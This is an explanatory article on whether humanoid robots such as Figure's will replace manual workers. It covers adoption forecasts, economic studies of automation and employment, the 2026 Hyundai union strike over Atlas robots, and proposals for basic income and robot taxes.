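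If the humanoid no longer needed help, its cost would fall to $6.25, and a special-purpose machine would have to replace 16,000 hours of work a year, or about eight full-time jobs, to compete with it. Better humanoids could therefore replace conventional automation as well as people, starting with jobs barely large enough to justify a special-purpose machine.

### How many humanoids will there be?

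In the August 2024 interview, Adcock forecast 10 billion humanoids by 2040, with 3 billion to 5 billion in the workforce and the rest with consumers. His later statements are less specific about the date. He told Sourcery that Figure could ship billions of robots for commercial work "if the robots work well". TIME reported that he said in July 2025 that general robotics would be solvable within 24 months, or by July 2027.

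Banks have published forecasts that are much lower or further in the future. The table shows how quickly the number of humanoids would have to double to meet each forecast, starting from the roughly 20,000 that customers installed in 2025.

| Forecast | Humanoids in use | Year | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adcock (2024) | 10 billion | 2040 | 9 to 10 months |
| Morgan Stanley (2025) | 1 billion | 2050 | 19 months |
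| UBS (2025) | 300 million | 2050 | 22 months |
| Bank of America (2025) | 3 billion | 2060 | 24 months |

Morgan Stanley assumed slow adoption until the mid-2030s and expected about 90% of the robots to do industrial and commercial work. Bank of America expected most of the 3 billion robots it forecast to be in homes. The forecasts differ so much partly because nobody knows whether ordinary families will want a humanoid. William Blair's report *Race to Infinite Labor* includes projections of the number of people over 65 per person of working age in the United States, Japan, China and the euro area. Aging would increase the need for workers without making robots any more capable of the work.

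Some of Morgan Stanley's price assumptions already look too cautious. The bank expected a humanoid in a rich country to cost about $200,000 in 2024 and $50,000 in 2050, but Unitree and 1X list robots at $30,000 or less today. If those robots become good enough for paid work, adoption could be faster than the bank expected. Their low prices are weaker evidence of faster adoption while so many of the humanoids sold are for entertainment.

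Adcock's 2040 forecast of 10 billion robots would require building an average of about 710 million a year from 2027 through 2040, roughly eight times the number of cars the world makes annually. At $20,000 each, the robots would cost $200 trillion in total, or about 12% of today's world GDP each year, not counting replacements for any that wore out. Figure would need 10,000 years to build them all at its long-term target of 1 million a year.

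Adcock forecasts 3 billion to 5 billion humanoids in the workforce, but only about 3.6 billion people work today, including office workers. Unless the robots were much slower than people, they would need to take over nearly all existing physical work and do a great deal of work that nobody now pays for.

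## What would happen to people who do manual work?

Adcock expects robots to take the jobs people don't want, then make physical work optional and goods cheap. He has said this would require some kind of basic income, but he hasn't said who would pay for it. Earlier industrial robots cut factory employment, although in Germany new service jobs made up for the losses. A robot that could do most manual work would leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into.

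### Adcock's answer

Adcock gave his fullest account in a 2023 New Atlas interview, *Getting philosophical with future robot overlord Brett Adcock*. He said companies could not find enough people to work in bad conditions at $20 an hour, so he did not expect robots to take jobs "at mass scale" in the near term. Given enough time, though, he thought robots would do everything at least as well as people. Physical work would then be "probably optional", and prices would fall because labor makes up so much of the cost of goods and services.

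His message has changed little since. He told Fortune (2024) that in the coming world "any physical labor is a choice". On its website, Figure promises that robots will end the need for "unsafe and undesirable jobs" and let future generations live "happier, more purposeful lives".

In 2023, Adcock suggested "some form of universal basic income", a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. He called it "almost a requirement" but didn't say how much it would be or how it would be funded. When the interviewer asked how to prevent the worst outcomes, he replied, "I don't know," then said good intentions would matter and a good future was not guaranteed. In Sourcery's 2026 account of his views on labor, he discusses the revenue robots could earn but not how the people they replace would live.

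Cheaper goods would help, but probably not enough. By the broad estimate in the previous section, manual work accounts for about 14% of US GDP. If robots did all of it for free and nothing else changed, prices would fall by roughly 14% on average. Someone working full-time at $20 an hour earns about $41,600 a year. For a basic income of $12,000 to buy as much, prices would have to fall by 71%. Prices could fall by more than 14% if software replaced office workers too, but rent depends partly on the price of land, and robots can't increase the supply of land in cities like San Francisco.

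### Tasks and jobs

Economists distinguish a task, such as changing a bed, from a job, which is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A home care aide changes beds, but also cooks, helps clients wash, and notices when someone has stopped eating. If a robot changed the beds, the aide might spend longer with each client or visit more of them, or the agency might employ fewer aides.

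*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, describes automation's opposing effects on the demand for labor. Machines displace workers from some tasks, which reduces demand. But they also lower costs, so customers buy more, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Over time, companies also create new tasks for people. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

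When automation makes a product cheaper, demand can grow enough to add jobs, as it did in weaving. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen wrote that machines replaced 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers grew because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. In the 20th century, most people had enough clothes, and further automation cut jobs.

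The effect on pay would depend on which tasks the robots took over. Autor and Neil Thompson argued in *Expertise* (2025) that automating a job's easier tasks tends to raise pay but reduce employment, because the remaining work requires more skill. Automating the harder tasks does the opposite, because more people can then do the job. A humanoid that carried lumber might therefore raise a carpenter's pay, while one that cut and fitted the joints would probably lower it.

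### What industrial robots did to jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it already had and how quickly those industries adopted robots in several European countries. An area with many car factories therefore counted as highly exposed, however many robots its own factories later bought. They did not compare areas by actual robot purchases because a local boom or slump might affect both those purchases and jobs.

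The areas most exposed to robots did worse on jobs and wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, after allowing for benefits that spread to other areas, such as cheaper goods. This amounts to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or roughly 400,000 in all. The local effects come fairly directly from the data, but these national estimates also rely on a model of how areas trade with one another.

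*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, used a similar method for Germany from 1994 to 2014 but found no change in total employment, even though Germany had several times as many robots per worker as the United States. Exposed areas lost manufacturing jobs, about two per robot in an early version of the study, but gained as many in services.

The German researchers also followed individual workers. People already in manufacturing were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to other work with the same employer. The losses came from companies hiring fewer young people. In the areas exposed to robots, productivity rose and workers' share of income fell. So even where robots did not reduce total employment, owners gained more than workers.

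German institutions may explain part of the difference. Unions and elected works councils there often accept flexible pay or new duties in return for job security, while American employers can usually lay people off more easily. If these institutions do explain it, the effect of humanoids will depend on labor law and bargaining as well as on the robots.

Care work is a more encouraging case. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. The robots, which included devices for lifting and monitoring residents, helped with the hardest parts of a job that nursing homes were struggling to fill.

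No comparable study of humanoids and employment appears to exist yet. At the latest estimate, only a few thousand humanoids were doing useful work, far too few to affect a national labor market.

### Could a humanoid break the pattern?

Workers who lost jobs to automation often moved to manual jobs that machines could not do. A welder replaced by an industrial arm could work in a warehouse or a hotel, because an arm built to weld car doors cannot do those jobs. Figure's goal is a general-purpose robot that can do nearly all manual work, so it might replace the welder there too.

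A simple calculation shows why the last few tasks matter. Suppose labor is the only cost of a service, robots do their share of the work at a quarter of the human cost, and the price falls by as much as the cost.

| Share of the work robots do | Fall in price | Output needed to keep every job |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 1.25 times as much |
| 40% | 30% | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 60% | 5 times |
| 95% | 71% | 20 times |
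| 100% | 75% | No amount is enough |

When robots do 40% of the work, customers have to buy 1.7 times as much to keep the same amount of work for people, and they might well do so after a 30% price cut. At 95%, they would have to buy 20 times as much after a 71% price cut, which is possible for a new product but hard to imagine for bed-making. Once robots do all the work, higher demand creates none for people.

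Restrepo examined the extreme case in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which assumes that machines can do all economically valuable work. In his model, people can still earn wages, but no more than it would cost to have machines do the same work. As computing power grows, labor's share of income falls toward zero. People might still be richer than they are today, but nearly all income would go to the owners of machines.

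Figure's current robots are a long way from that; they failed in 44% of attempts at three familiar chores. A humanoid that couldn't do some tasks would leave them for people, and those tasks could become more valuable. Customers may also prefer a person for some jobs even when a robot is capable, as many would for bathing an elderly parent.

The speed of adoption matters too. If each humanoid did the work of one person, producing a million a year, Figure's long-term target, could displace up to a million workers annually. American employers laid off or dismissed about 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, so a large economy could probably absorb a change of that size if it were spread widely. A town that lost its warehouse jobs in one year would have much more trouble. If there were billions of humanoids by 2040, as Adcock forecasts, adoption would be far too fast for the usual adjustment,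 in which older workers retire and younger ones train for something else.

### Is there a shortage of workers?

Adcock's claim that robots will fill empty jobs is stronger in some industries than in others. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US manufacturers had about a million vacancies in spring 2022 but only around 400,000 by mid-2025, when they were cutting jobs overall. Retirements could make hiring harder again. In 2024, the consultancy Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute projected that US manufacturers would need 3.8 million new workers by 2033, 2.8 million of them to replace retirees, and that 1.9 million of the jobs could go unfilled. The Manufacturing Institute is part of an industry association, so it has an interest in drawing attention to shortages.

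Warehouses have trouble keeping workers. Adcock cited a leaked Amazon memo warning that the company could run out of people to hire. In 2021 the New York Times reported that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150% a year, or 150 hires to keep 100 jobs filled. Robots could help with the shortage, but so could better pay or a slower pace.

Amazon's plans show how a company can replace jobs without firing anyone. In October 2025, the New York Times described internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team hoped to avoid more than 600,000 US hires by 2033, while the company sold twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents gave an incomplete picture of its hiring plans. If the plan worked, current employees might notice little, but people looking for their first job would find fewer openings, as young Germans did.

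The case for a labor shortage is most convincing in care work, because demand will rise as populations age. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US home health and personal care aides will grow by 17% from 2024 to 2034, with about 766,000 openings a year. Japan's health ministry expects to need 570,000 more care workers in fiscal 2040 than it had in 2022. But only about a tenth of the American openings come from growth. The rest come from aides who retire or leave, and the median wage in 2024 was under $17 an hour.

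Economists would point out that a labor shortage depends on the wage offered. Employers who cannot fill a job at $20 an hour can offer $24. A robot that does the same work for $16.25, as in the previous section's example, removes much of the pressure to raise pay. Robots could therefore fill real vacancies and still hold down pay for the people who remain.

Supporters also argue that, regardless of shortages, robots could spare people from harmful work. Manual work can ruin people's backs, knees and lungs, and few people would choose to spend 40 years lifting boxes if they could have the same income without it. In the 2023 interview, Adcock said that people have "one lifetime" and should not spend most of it on an assembly line. If robots took over the most harmful tasks and workers kept a good share of the gains, most people would probably welcome the change.

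### The Hyundai strike

In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean owner of Boston Dynamics, unveiled the production version of the Atlas humanoid. Its share price reached record highs on plans to deploy the robot from 2028. The union at Hyundai Motor warned of "employment shocks" (ARY News, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026). It said in a statement that "not a single robot" could enter a worksite without an agreement between labor and management (The Korea Times, January 22, 2026).

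The union then made robots part of its annual wage talks. It demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", and in June more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted to authorize a strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). But workers also wanted a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit, so the vote does not show how many would have gone on strike over robots alone.

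Hyundai played down the connection between its robots and the strike. In July it said that the first Atlas robots would work only at its US plant and that the union's demands concerned pay and conditions (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). The written demand about AI makes this account hard to accept in full, and *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) later described robotics as one of the main obstacles to a deal.

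After partial stoppages beginning in July, the union held its first full-day strike in ten years on August 21. Four days later the two sides reached a tentative agreement. It included the following terms:

- Base pay rises by 4.1%, with a bonus of 400% of monthly base pay and further payments in cash and shares.
- Hyundai will hire 500 technical workers between 2027 and 2028 for its Korean production lines.
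- The retirement age will rise from 60 if the law changes.
- Hyundai will share its progress on new technology and discuss the effects on employment when it starts new businesses.

AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) describes the last term, which promises discussion of jobs but does not guarantee them. This falls well short of the veto that the union claimed in January. Members still approved the agreement, with 61.55% of 31,166 voters in favor. The Korea Times (2026) also reported the union's estimate that the strikes had cost Hyundai 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. Hyundai's own estimate was at least 1 trillion won.

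*A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots* (Pearl, 2026), written during the talks, argued that the union mainly wanted a deal to limit the harm to workers when robots arrived. The result fits that reading, though it offers them little protection. If members typically stay for 30 years, about 1,300 leave each year. Unless Hyundai hires many people beyond the 500 recruits over two years, its Korean workforce could shrink without layoffs. The demand to retire later also complicates Figure's talk of undesirable jobs, since these workers were asking to stay on the assembly line longer.

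In September, Hyundai began fully operating a center in Georgia to train and test its Atlas robots, and it plans to use about 25,000 of them at Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide over the next few years, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). The Korean union has little say over the Georgia plant. As of 2025, the main American car workers' union, the UAW, had not organized that plant or the BMW plant where Figure tested its robots. Companies can therefore introduce humanoids first where workers have less power to object.

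### Unions and public opinion in the United States

Several American unions have fought over automation, but none appears to have had a comparable dispute over humanoids. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. The contract they ratified in 2025 raised wages by 62% over six years, kept a ban on fully automated equipment and tied some new technology to job guarantees. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers and warehouse workers, backed California bills to require a person in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

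The dockworkers won more than Hyundai's union did, partly because shippers cannot easily move a port. A warehouse company can often build its next automated site in another state.

Public opinion is closer to Figure's stated mission than to its larger ambition. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 85% of Americans favored limiting machines mainly to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for people, and 58% wanted a limit on how many jobs businesses could automate, even where machines were better and cheaper. In Pew results published in 2025, 64% of the public and 39% of the AI experts surveyed expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Neither survey was specifically about humanoids, and views may have changed since 2017.

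### Who would get the income?

Several technology leaders share Adcock's hope for a world of optional work. Elon Musk has promised a "universal high income" but, as Fortune (2026) noted, has not explained how it would work. In Moonshots' *Andrew Yang* (2026), Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on basic income, doubted there was a smooth path to Musk's version and warned of "rampant social unrest" without quick action. The British minister Jason Stockwood has also called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI, according to Rogelberg's *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (2026).

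Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP and more than 60% of what the federal government collected in 2025. Much of the federal revenue comes from taxes on wages, which would shrink as robots replaced workers, so the government would have to tax profits, property, consumption or robots.

A robot tax would make employers pay more for automation, either to slow it down or to raise money for displaced workers. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US tax system took more than 25% of labor income but only about 5% of the income from equipment and software. A company may therefore save tax by installing a machine that is no more productive than the worker it replaces. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022) that the best tax on robots would be about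 1% to 3.7%, because a higher one would sacrifice too much output. Robots are also hard to define for tax purposes, because a humanoid that washes dishes would presumably count even though an ordinary dishwasher does the same work.

Senator Bernie Sanders and his staff proposed several measures in an October 2025 report, including a robot tax and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. A shorter week would spread the remaining work among more people, but it would do little for someone whose occupation had disappeared.

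Other proposals would give people a share of the capital. Alaska has done this with oil since 1982, investing part of the revenue in a public fund and paying each resident an annual dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Giving everyone a robot to lease out would add only modestly to their income. A $20,000 humanoid leased at $500 a month for five years would bring in $30,000, or $2,000 a year after subtracting its price but before repairs. Competition would reduce that further as robots became cheaper. Shares in a broad fund would be safer, since the largest profits might go to chipmakers, landowners or the companies that use the robots.

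Opponents' strongest argument is about power. The New Atlas interviewer raised the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that ordinary people's rights rest partly on the value of their labor and their ability to withhold it. Adcock did not really answer. Hyundai's workers could win higher pay because the company built fewer cars each day they were out. People living on a basic income could still vote and protest, but they could not stop production by staying at home. If a later government cut the payment, they would have much less to bargain with. Opponents therefore want binding agreements on jobs and ownership to be made while employers still need human workers.
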